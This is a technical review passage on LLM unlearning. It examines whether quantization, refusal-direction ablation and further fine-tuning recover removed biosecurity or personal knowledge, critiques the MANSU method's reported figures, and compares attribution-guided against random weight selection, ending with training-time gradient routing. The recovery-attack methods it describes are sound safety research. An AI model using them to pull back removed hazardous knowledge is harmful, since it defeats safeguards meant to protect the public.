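*probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an attempt to recover biosecurity knowledge from six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B by cancelling the direction in their activations that produces refusals. Only one model, a variant of RMU, allowed a clean test, since the others were too damaged or had no clear refusal direction. Its accuracy didn't recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out gains of more than 1.4 points. Refusal therefore wasn't keeping this model's score low. But the knowledge could still be hidden in some other way, so a failed recovery attempt doesn't prove that it was removed.

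### What rounding does to small updates

Quantization is a recovery test that many users run without meaning to. To fit a model on cheaper hardware, they store each weight at one of a small number of levels, 16 of them for 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the formula for evenly spaced levels and $N$ bits:

$$Q(w)=w_{\min}+\Delta\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

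If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds them to levels spaced $\Delta = 0.1$ apart. When unlearning raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. When it raises a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the stored value rises from 0.3 to 0.4, which is five times the original change. For a weight at a random position between two levels, a change $\delta$ smaller than $\Delta$ changes the stored value with probability $\delta/\Delta$.

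Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first showed that quantization can restore forgotten content, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (ICLR 2025). *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that they found recovery of up to 83%. To prevent this, they use attribution to find the weights that matter most to the forget set and update only those, with a learning rate large enough for the changes to survive rounding. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* replicates the finding on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, instead of the original MUSE and Llama-2-7B, and extends the test to pruning.

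Newer results vary with the task. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tests its unlearning method under 4-bit quantization. On MUSE's forgotten news articles, quantization raised the knowledge score from 19.4 to 28.8 and the verbatim recall score from 1.1 to 5.8. On the Harry Potter novels, the knowledge score fell from 30.9 to 25.5 and recall hardly changed. The paper describes forget-set memorization as low after quantization on both tasks. This is fair for verbatim recall, but it doesn't account for the news knowledge score rising by nearly half.

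### How MANSU tries to make forgetting permanent

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu designed MANSU, the method in *Forgetting That Sticks*, so that its changes would survive quantization. They start from an estimate of how large an update can be. If the retain loss may rise by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and training changes $n$ weights, then

$$|\Delta\theta_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{n\bar F}},$$

where $\bar F$ is the average Fisher score of those weights on the retain set. With all 8.03 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, $\varepsilon_r=0.02$ and $\bar F=1$, the limit is about $2.2\times10^{-6}$. The quantization format, NF4, has 16 unequal levels that lie closest together near zero, and Sadhu and colleagues put its narrowest bins at about $8.4\times10^{-4}$. The limit is about 380 times smaller. By this formula, an update could reach the bin width only if it changed fewer than 57,000 weights.

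Quantization rounds away most changes of that size, but it need not undo the unlearning. If the weights are spread evenly within their rounding bins, about 0.26% of the changes carry a weight into the next bin. In this model, those 21 million weights each move about 380 times as far as unlearning had moved them, so the average change stays the same. The measured recovery was also partial. Gradient ascent on all the weights cut biosecurity accuracy from 76.3% to 26.0%, and quantization raised it only to 31.0%, recovering a tenth of the loss. If rounding had erased the whole update, accuracy would have returned to about 76%.

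MANSU has four steps:

1. Run EAP-IG on 50 forget questions and select the MLP layers with the highest total scores. For biosecurity these are layers 14, 19, 29, 30 and 31 of Llama's 32, counting from 0.
2. Compute each selected weight's Fisher score on the retain set and freeze the highest scorers. Sadhu and colleagues call this a null-space projection, but in practice it is a second mask.
3. Train the remaining selected weights for up to 30 steps of gradient ascent, with a heavy penalty on any change in the model's predictions on MMLU questions. Keep the checkpoint that forgets most while losing at most 0.08 on MMLU.
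4. Increase every nonzero change smaller than the minimum, $8.4\times10^{-4}$, to that minimum, keeping its sign.

The whole procedure takes 45 minutes on one H200 GPU, 20 of them for EAP-IG.

Sadhu and colleagues prove that restricting the update to some layers gives a tighter bound on the rise in retain loss than a global projection does. But the proof holds for any choice of layers, including a random one. It also assumes that the total size of the update is fixed, whereas the minimum in step 4 makes the update larger.

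The paper is inconsistent about how many weights change. The main text lists ten layers and gives their share of the parameters as 3.2%, while the appendix gives five layers as the standard setting. Each MLP layer has 176 million weights, so five layers hold 11% of the model and ten hold 22%. According to the appendix, 11% of the parameters are open to training and 3.2% end up with different values. The freezing might explain this gap, but the paper gives two thresholds for it. One freezes only the top 1% of the selected weights, and the other freezes every weight whose score is above a tenth of the average, which could be most of them.

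The appendix also contradicts step 4, which it describes as setting small changes back to zero. The two versions give very different results at the reported learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The AdamW optimizer typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so 30 steps move it by no more than about $3\times10^{-5}$, a small fraction of the minimum. If step 4 sets such changes to zero, almost nothing remains of the training. If it increases them to the minimum, each weight moves at least 28 times as far as training had moved it, and training determines only the direction.

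Increasing them also conflicts with the formula that motivated the method. If 3.2% of the weights each move by $8.4\times10^{-4}$, the formula predicts that retain loss will rise by about 90, which would make the model unusable, but MMLU fell by only three points. The assumed Fisher average of 1 is probably much too high, which would make the limit of $2.2\times10^{-6}$ too low.

The minimum also does not guarantee survival for every weight, because it is only 70% of the width of the narrowest bins, and bins further from zero are wider. Sadhu and colleagues report that 65% of the selected weights lie in the narrow region, where a weight's size is at most 8% of the scale that NF4 uses. They also report an average weight size of 60% of that scale. These figures can't both be right, because if 65% of the weights are that small, the average can be at most about 40%.

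### MANSU's results

The main test removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper reports two different results for SimNPO, and the table includes both.

| Method | Biosecurity accuracy | After 4-bit quantization | Retain split | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.763 | – | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.235 |
| Gradient ascent, MLP layers 14–16 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.483 |
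| NPO | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| SimNPO, main results | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.295 |
| SimNPO, appendix | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.303 | 0.553 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.390 | 0.523 | 0.573 |

MANSU removes 65% of the model's accuracy above guessing before quantization and 73% after it. It balances forgetting and general ability clearly better than both versions of gradient ascent. But NPO, which uses no attribution and no minimum update, removes nearly as much, 62% before quantization and 66% after it. Sadhu and colleagues describe a test set of 100 questions, but judging by scores such as 0.763, it probably has about 300. If so, MANSU's lead over NPO before quantization is four questions.

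MANSU damages retained knowledge more than its MMLU score suggests. Accuracy on the retain split fell from 0.763 to 0.523, a loss of 47% of the accuracy above guessing. The paper's stated goal was to stay within two points of the original model on both the retain set and general benchmarks, but MANSU missed it by one point on MMLU and by 22 on the retain split. MMLU is also an easier test for this method than it looks, because training penalizes changed predictions on other MMLU questions.

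If the appendix's result for SimNPO is correct, it contradicts the claim that no existing method can forget, survive quantization and stay useful all at once. SimNPO would have reduced accuracy to chance, with only 0.004 recovered after quantization, and scored two points lower than MANSU on MMLU, though it would also have lost more performance on the retain split. NPO forgets chemistry better than MANSU, with an accuracy of 0.227 after quantization against MANSU's 0.307, but scores about five points lower on MMLU.

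On Qwen-3-8B, MANSU forgot much less. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.617, then to 0.581 after quantization. MMLU was 0.729, compared with 0.741 originally. On MUSE, MANSU's score for the forgotten text dropped from 0.365 to 0.005 and stayed there after quantization, but its utility score was only 0.006. All the other methods that edit weights also scored close to zero on MUSE's forgotten text, and none of their scores rose by more than about 0.01 after quantization.

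MANSU's accuracy fell further under quantization in all eight combinations of model and benchmark in the main results. Sadhu and colleagues explain that a weight change large enough to cross a rounding boundary may grow when the weight rounds to the next level. But rounding also disturbs weights that carry no forgotten content, and this general damage can also lower accuracy. The original model wasn't quantized for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the four-point drop on biosecurity would have occurred without unlearning.

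### Removing one part of MANSU at a time

Each ablation changes only one part of the method. The random-mask control runs MANSU on five randomly chosen MLP layers. The last column gives circuit attribution divergence (CAD), the paper's measure of how far unlearning has altered the selected circuit.

| Version | Biosecurity accuracy | Change after quantization | MMLU | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 | −0.040 | 0.573 | 1.143 |
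| No minimum update | 0.513 | −0.008 | 0.471 | 1.091 |
| No freezing by Fisher score | 0.451 | −0.019 | 0.449 | 1.063 |
| Five random layers | 0.500 | −0.024 | 0.470 | 0.743 |
| The lowest-scoring layers | 0.551 | +0.028 | 0.451 | 0.511 |
| Global projection with a minimum update | 0.697 | +0.013 | 0.443 | 0.672 |

Editing the layers chosen by EAP-IG removes 65% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the content to be forgotten, compared with 51% for randomly chosen layers, and keeps MMLU ten points higher. This supports the choice of layers, but the comparison uses only one random draw. The forgetting also persists after quantization when the random layers are edited, so MANSU doesn't need the right layers to withstand quantization.

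It doesn't seem to need the minimum update either. Without the minimum, the changes should be far too small to survive quantization, and accuracy should rise towards the original 0.763, but it fell from 0.513 to 0.505. The minimum does go with more forgetting at full precision, as one would expect from a larger update.

The MMLU column is hard to explain. Every altered version scores at least ten points below the full method, even the one that leaves out the minimum and so makes smaller changes. That version lost 0.132 from the original score, although the checkpoint rule allows only 0.08. The paper also reports the full method's MMLU loss inconsistently, as 0.030 in the main results, 0.115 in the tables that vary the settings, and 0.075 in the discussion of the ablations. If the true loss is 0.115, the full method scores 0.488 and its advantage over the random layers shrinks from ten points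 to two. The comparison then depends mainly on seven points of biosecurity accuracy from one run.

### Circuit attribution divergence

CAD is meant to distinguish a model whose circuit for the content is gone from one that only blocks the output. It runs EAP-IG again after unlearning and compares the score $s_e$ of each connection $e$ in the original circuit:

$$\mathrm{CAD}=\frac{\sum_e |s_e(\theta)-s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_e |s_e(\theta)|},$$

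where $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one. If two connections with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 fall to 0.1 and zero, CAD is 0.9. If both fall to zero, it is 1. LUNAR, which trains one matrix outside the circuit to redirect activations, scores 0.04 on biosecurity even though accuracy falls to 0.621.

A CAD score above 1 is not stronger evidence of removal than a score of 1. If the two connections change to −0.6 and −0.4, CAD is 2, but the circuit now pushes against the right answer as strongly as it used to push towards it. To do that, the model must still distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. A circuit that had disappeared would score exactly 1, so MANSU's 1.143 means that some connections reversed or grew.

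General damage also raises CAD. In the run where SimNPO's MMLU fell to 0.295, its CAD was 1.433, higher than MANSU's. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measure how far activations outside the circuit shift, and look for a high CAD with a small shift. The shift is 0.138 for MANSU and 0.870 for SimNPO, so MANSU's changes are more concentrated, as expected when training can alter only five layers. Inside the circuit, the reported shift equals CAD to three decimal places for every gradient ascent and preference method, even though the two formulas measure different things, so those figures may be wrong.

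CAD also can't independently confirm the choice of layers, because it relies on the same attribution method that chose them. If EAP-IG misses a second route to the answer, MANSU doesn't change that route and CAD doesn't measure it. If CAD always covers the original circuit, as its definition implies, the random-layer control will score lower even if it removes the facts equally well.

Recovery tests would provide the missing evidence, but the paper reports none apart from quantization. Testing with changed prompts is especially relevant because three of the five chosen layers are the last three in the model, where Guo and colleagues would expect the model to turn a stored fact into an answer. They found that a fact can survive changes to that stage and come out in another question format. MANSU uses multiple-choice questions both to select the layers and to measure forgetting on WMDP, so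 an open question might still draw out the same knowledge. Further training would be a more severe test of the claim of permanent removal. Boglioni and colleagues use this test in LACUNA on models where they know which weights hold the facts.

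## Testing whether it matters which weights are changed

Attribution-guided unlearning assumes that the attribution method finds the weights that store the unwanted content. It also assumes that changing the weights it selects removes the content with less damage than changing other weights would. Either assumption can hold without the other, because the weights that store the content may be harmful to change, and a method that misses them may still select weights that are safe to change.

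A random-mask control tests the claim about damage by running the same unlearning procedure on an equally large, randomly chosen set of weights. The claim about location is harder to test, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a phone number. Checking attribution methods against each other is circular, because two methods that favour large gradients will agree even if the number is stored elsewhere. A successful edit is also only weak evidence for a proposed location unless the experimenter shows that edits in other places fail. Wang and Veitch (2025) examine how strongly such edits support a proposed location in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*

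### Early doubts from knowledge editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison for causal tracing. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact at that layer with ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, which inserts a new and false answer by changing one MLP matrix. Their measure of success was the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability:

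$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Tracing measures how much of the answer returns when activations are restored, and this barely predicted how well edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, its correlation with edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

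ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so this test left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer, which is closer to unlearning. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

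They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Information accumulates as it passes through the model, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows which layers carry the fact, but it may not show which to edit. Their main tests measured only the model's answers after the edit, so the unedited layers may still have held the original fact.

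### Finding memorized text

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, directly tested whether attribution methods can locate memorized text. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as a coronavirus variant, and used models trained before then. For each sentence, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model until it had memorized the text, changing only a random 1% of the MLP value vectors. They then used attribution methods to look for the neurons those vectors belonged to.

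In a second test, they used text that the models had memorized during pretraining. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that each method ranked highest for one passage, then measured how many tokens of that passage and of other memorized passages the model still predicted correctly. Switching neurons off makes a model forget a passage only if its recall depends on them, whereas fine-tuning can make it forget even when it changes the wrong neurons. The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B. Hard Concrete and Slimming, both adapted from pruning, train a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while still letting the model recall the passage.

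| Method | Share of the 1% of trained neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Size of the activation | 7.9% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

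All the methods found far more of the right neurons than chance, so attribution scores contain information about the neurons' location. But even the best method missed about 60% of them when limited to selecting as many neurons as there were to find. The neurons it found were also involved in other passages. When Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons for one postal address in GPT-2 XL, the model lost parts of other addresses too.

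Better localization also did little to improve the trade-off between forgetting and damage. Hard Concrete found nearly three times as many of the trained neurons as integrated gradients, but at a similar level of forgetting, the two methods did about the same damage to other passages. Switching off 0.1% of neurons, chosen by Hard Concrete, lowered scores by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages. Switching off 0.5%, chosen by integrated gradients, lowered them by 32.3 and 4.9 points.

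### Random selection against WAGLE and MemFlex

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters when unlearning is done by fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B on TOFU, then used NPO to unlearn 10% of its fictitious authors, updating only 10% of the MLP value vectors. They selected the vectors by WAGLE, MemFlex or activation size, with three random selections as controls. AUES summarises the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, and MU95 is the forget quality at 95% of the original utility. Higher is better for both.

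| Vectors chosen by | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo2 AUES | OLMo2 MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Size of the activation | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection scored best in every column. On Llama, its lead over WAGLE in AUES is smaller than the spread between random draws (a standard deviation of 0.005), so that comparison is a tie. On OLMo2, its lead of 0.065 is far larger than the spread. All the MU95 values are far from zero, the best possible score. The original models scored −20.37 and −21.10, so with NPO and a mask this small, the models forgot rather little before losing 5% of their utility under every selection method.

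Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each selection so that unlearning ran almost to complete forgetting. Random selection needed a rate of 0.00006, compared with 0.00001 for WAGLE. The vectors that WAGLE selected therefore seem to have responded faster to unlearning, as expected with a gradient-based score, but the damage rose at least as fast.

Lee and colleagues adapted WAGLE and MemFlex to select value vectors, which neither was designed to do. WAGLE scores individual weights, so they averaged its scores over each vector. MemFlex selects whole modules, so they applied its rule to vectors instead. They acknowledge that these changes may not reflect what the designers intended. The 10% mask is also unfavourable to WAGLE, whose designers used masks of 80% to 95%. If WAGLE gives its highest scores to weights that matter to both sets, a mask this small will consist mostly of weights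 that are risky to change.

They therefore reran the comparison with WAGLE's original procedure, updating the top 80% of individual weights. WAGLE scored 0.532 on AUES and −13.54 on MU95, and random masks scored 0.536 and −11.40. In two further runs, one with 5% of the vectors and one with RMU instead of NPO, WAGLE was ahead by 0.005 on AUES and behind on MU95. They did no such rerun for MemFlex.

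The 80% result conflicts with WAGLE's own test with NPO, in which a random mask kept much less utility. Random masks of this size gave nearly identical results here, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so an unlucky draw probably doesn't explain the poor random result in the WAGLE paper. A more plausible explanation is that some runs had gone further than others, since Jia and colleagues compared the models at the end of each run without matching them on utility.

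### Unlearning in a known location

WAGLE and MemFlex might lose to random choice because they select the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

1. Fine-tune the model on the retain set only, with all weights free. This is the retrained reference.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by updating only these vectors, the oracle region.
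4. Separately, unlearn it by updating another random 10% that took no part in step 2.

The experiment used four losses on both models, with five seeds for each combination. With NPO on Llama, the oracle region scored 0.619 on AUES and the random region 0.625. Over the 16 comparisons (four losses, two models and two measures), the oracle region did better in nine, about what chance would give, and no p-value was below 0.3. When the experiment was repeated on LUME's invented personal records, the oracle region scored 0.482 and the random region 0.473, with a p-value of 0.44.

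These results rule out a large benefit more firmly than a small one. Given the spread between seeds, a true difference in AUES of more than about 0.02 is unlikely for NPO on Llama. MU95 varied much more, so a real advantage of two units could have gone unnoticed. WAGLE trailed random choice by less than that on the same model.

One possible explanation is that losses such as NPO only penalize unwanted outputs and give each weight no target, so training doesn't use the information about location. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the loss on Llama with the squared distance between each layer's MLP output and that of the retrained reference. The random vectors reproduced the reference's outputs about as well as the oracle vectors.

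A small example with two value vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, shows how this can happen. Suppose that training stored a phone number by adding $\Delta$ to $v_1$, and that unlearning may change only $v_2$. A question about the number activates the two neurons at 2 and 1, so the stored change contributes $2\Delta$. Subtracting $2\Delta$ from $v_2$ cancels it exactly:

$$2\,(v_1+\Delta)+1\,(v_2-2\Delta)=2v_1+v_2 .$$

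On this question, the model now behaves as if it had never learned the number. But a reworded question might give the two neurons activations of 2 and 0. Then $v_2$ contributes nothing, and the full $2\Delta$ returns. Further training could have the same effect if it happened to change $v_2$. Removing $\Delta$ from $v_1$ would have worked in every case.

Equal scores on the forget and retain sets therefore don't imply equally thorough removal. Lee and colleagues didn't run recovery tests, so we don't know whether targeting the oracle region would have made the forgetting last longer. They also note that they studied only MLPs, and that confining the forget set to 10% of the vectors is artificial. The results might differ in a model that learned everything with all its weights free to change.

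### LACUNA's known locations

Boglioni and colleagues designed LACUNA to test location and recovery together. They continued pretraining its two OLMo models on 7.7 billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining text made up 4.3 billion of these and could update every weight. The rest described 1,200 invented people in articles, posts, reviews and question–answer pairs. The researchers divided these people into six groups and gave each group a separate, non-overlapping 5% mask. The masks excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Masks of 1% and 2% were too small for the models to memorize the details reliably.

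The people to forget come from three groups and the people to retain from three others, so the forget mask covers 15% of the eligible weights. The localization score is an AUC, which here is the probability that unlearning changed a random weight inside the forget mask more than a random weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance. Boglioni and colleagues also tried scores that account for direction, such as whether unlearning reversed the change made in training, and credited each method with its best score.

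They tested four methods. SimNPO updates all the weights, MemFlex and AlphaEdit select components, and OracleGrad applies gradient difference only to the weights in the forget mask. The table gives the results for email addresses, with the smaller model first. Exact memorization is the percentage of answer tokens that the model still ranks first.

| Method (1B / 7B) | Localization score | Exact memorization, forget set | Exact memorization, retain set | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU (points) |
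|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2 / 37.1 | 58.8 / 69.2 | 4.5% / 1.5% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 100 | 1.7% / 0.0% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7 / 9.8 | 100 / 100 | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 100 / 100 | 99.9% / 99.9% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

OracleGrad gives the best overall result at both sizes, even though its loss, gradient difference, is one of the simplest. SimNPO forgets well and keeps the retained answers, but it lowers the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on which detail it removes, and the smaller model's by at most three. SimNPO ran for 200 passes at the same learning rate on both models. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate might have prevented the larger model's drop.

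MemFlex is a less clear case. On the larger model, it removed email addresses as completely as OracleGrad did and lowered the MMLU score no more, even though its localization score was no better than chance. But it also reduced the probability of the correct answers on the retained data almost to zero. Exact memorization doesn't measure this damage, because those answers still ranked first.

To test recovery, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on memorized details of people who were in neither set. They then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten details and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite a localization score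 of about 0.515. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. Precise changes were therefore associated with lasting forgetting of email addresses, but they weren't necessary for lasting forgetting of every type of detail.

### Limits of LACUNA's evidence

The localization scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex are weak evidence of how well these methods would find content in an ordinary model. LACUNA scatters each mask at random over individual weights, so every large component contains about the same share of the forget mask. A method that selects layers or modules will therefore score about 0.5 whichever ones it selects. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the selected components and found it no better. In early trials, masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons stored the details about as well as the scattered masks, so a version of LACUNA with such masks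 would be a fairer test of these methods.

OracleGrad, by contrast, scores high by construction because it can change only weights inside the mask. Its score is below 1, presumably because some of those weights hardly moved.

LACUNA also doesn't show why OracleGrad works, because it doesn't test gradient difference on either a random mask of the same size or all the weights. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its loss, how many weights it changes and where those weights are, so any of these could explain its better results. Changing only 15% of the weights may be enough to preserve the MMLU score, wherever those weights are.

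The existing six masks are enough to set up this control. They cover 30% of the eligible weights, so no group used the other 70%. Running gradient difference on a random 15% of the eligible weights, all taken from the unused ones, would show whether it matters that the update changes weights that store the forgotten details. A second run could use a random 15% taken from all the eligible weights, which would include some that store the retained people's details. Comparing the two runs would show how much of OracleGrad's success comes from leaving those weights unchanged.

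The task is also easier than most deletion requests. The forget and retain sets always cover different kinds of detail, because some methods did badly in early trials when both sets covered the same kind. A model could therefore pass by refusing to give anyone's email address. The results don't show whether a model can forget one person's address and still give another's.

### Reconciling the two experiments

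Both studies trained content into known weights, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions. Their designs differ in nearly every other respect:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | MLP value vectors | Individual weights in attention and MLPs |
| Share holding the forget set | 10% | 15% of eligible weights |
| How the content got there | Short fine-tuning after the retain set | Long pretraining, mixed with ordinary text |
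| Where the retained details are | Anywhere | In separate masks |
| Compared with | The same loss on a random region of equal size | Other methods, with other losses and other numbers of weights |
| Recovery test | None | Further training, then repeated prompting |

Lee and colleagues show that, for the same loss and number of vectors, changing vectors in the right location gives no clear advantage on the original questions. LACUNA doesn't contradict this, since it never makes that comparison. Its new evidence is about recovery, which Lee and colleagues didn't measure. If unlearning elsewhere merely cancels the stored content, as in the example with $v_1$ and $v_2$, the results for the two locations would look equal at first and differ after further training. This would fit both studies, but nobody has confirmed it, because neither study measured recovery with an equally large random mask.

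Whether the retained details are stored in separate weights may also matter. In LACUNA, the oracle mask contains none of the weights trained on the retained people. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the retain set had already shaped all the weights, including those that later stored the forget set, so confining the update to the oracle region protected the retained answers less. Ordinary pretraining is more like this second case.

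### Running a fair control

A practitioner who wants to know whether an attribution score helps on a particular task can run this comparison:

1. Keep the loss, the retain data and the number of trainable weights the same for the selected mask and the random ones.
2. Draw some random masks from the whole model. Draw others with the same number of weights in each layer and type of matrix as the selected mask.
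3. Tune the learning rate separately for each kind of mask, with the same number of trials.
4. Compare forgetting at the same utility floor, and report the full curve.
5. Repeat the recovery tests on every model.
6. Include an equally well-tuned run with no mask.

Comparing the selected mask with the matched masks in step 2 shows whether the score adds anything beyond a choice of layers. This matters because the layer explained most of the variation in Hase and colleagues' experiments. If the selected mask beats masks drawn from the whole model but not matched ones, a simple rule such as "update the middle MLPs" would work as well. Separate tuning matters because the learning rates for WAGLE and random choice differed sixfold. A rate that suits the selected mask may barely change the weights in a random one, which makes the selection look better than it is.

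Comparing the selected mask with one random mask isn't enough, and MANSU's test with random layers has the same weakness. If the attribution score is useless, the selected mask is effectively another random mask, and it will beat all $n$ others with probability $1/(n+1)$. That probability is 17% with five random masks and 5% with 19. At half an hour per run, as for WAGLE on Llama-2-7B, 19 runs take about ten hours.

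Large masks make it hard to detect whether the choice of weights matters. Two masks that each cover 10% of the weights share on average a tenth of their selection, but at 80% they share four-fifths, so the comparison depends on the few weights that one mask freezes and the other doesn't. Adding a mask of the lowest-scoring weights gives a sharper contrast. If it does as well as a mask of the highest-scoring weights, the score isn't helping.

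### Confining content during training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can decide in advance which part of the network learns from which data, and so doesn't have to search for the content later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that does this by multiplying the gradients during training by a mask that depends on the example. For instance, the mask can let only a chosen group of neurons learn from texts about viruses. LACUNA uses the same technique to choose which weights learn about its invented people.

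Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version for removing a whole field of knowledge, selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, and treated the articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved weights.
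- For a tenth of the other articles, the software sets the reserved weights to zero before the model makes its predictions. The model thus learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles update all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. This does little harm to the model's other knowledge because the model has been trained to work without them. LACUNA and the experiment by Lee and colleagues confined what the model learned to particular weights but didn't train it to work without those weights.

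The main alternative is to leave biology articles out of the training data. Filtering misses the biology in articles with other labels, such as many on medicine or chemistry. At the same loss on general topics, the model trained with SGTM had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computation than normal training to reach the same general performance.

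SGTM tolerates wrong labels because, once the reserved weights hold most of what the model has learned about a field, unlabelled texts from that field mainly update those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled content had leaked into the other weights. This share fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

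The removal was also hard to undo with further training. The table shows how much fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other articles it took to bring the Wikipedia model's loss on biology back to that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after normal training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
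| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU and about as long as leaving the articles out of training. Part of its small lead over the weaker filter may be because the SGTM model was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a filtered model early to match the SGTM model's general loss, the two recovered at similar rates in the later stages.

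This is the best evidence so far that removal can last when we know where the knowledge is stored. However, the models were trained in a way designed for removal, and the largest was about thirty times smaller than the ones in most unlearning experiments. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because models this small can't answer questions such as those in WMDP. An attacker could also put the missing information in the prompt.

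The developer also has to choose the content before training. This is feasible for a field such as virology, and one training run then gives both a full model for trusted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. Boglioni and colleagues recommend the same approach for sensitive personal data, since a dense model may not, on its own, store such data in any particular place. But a person who asks for deletion after the model is finished benefits only if the developer had already set aside weights for data like theirs.
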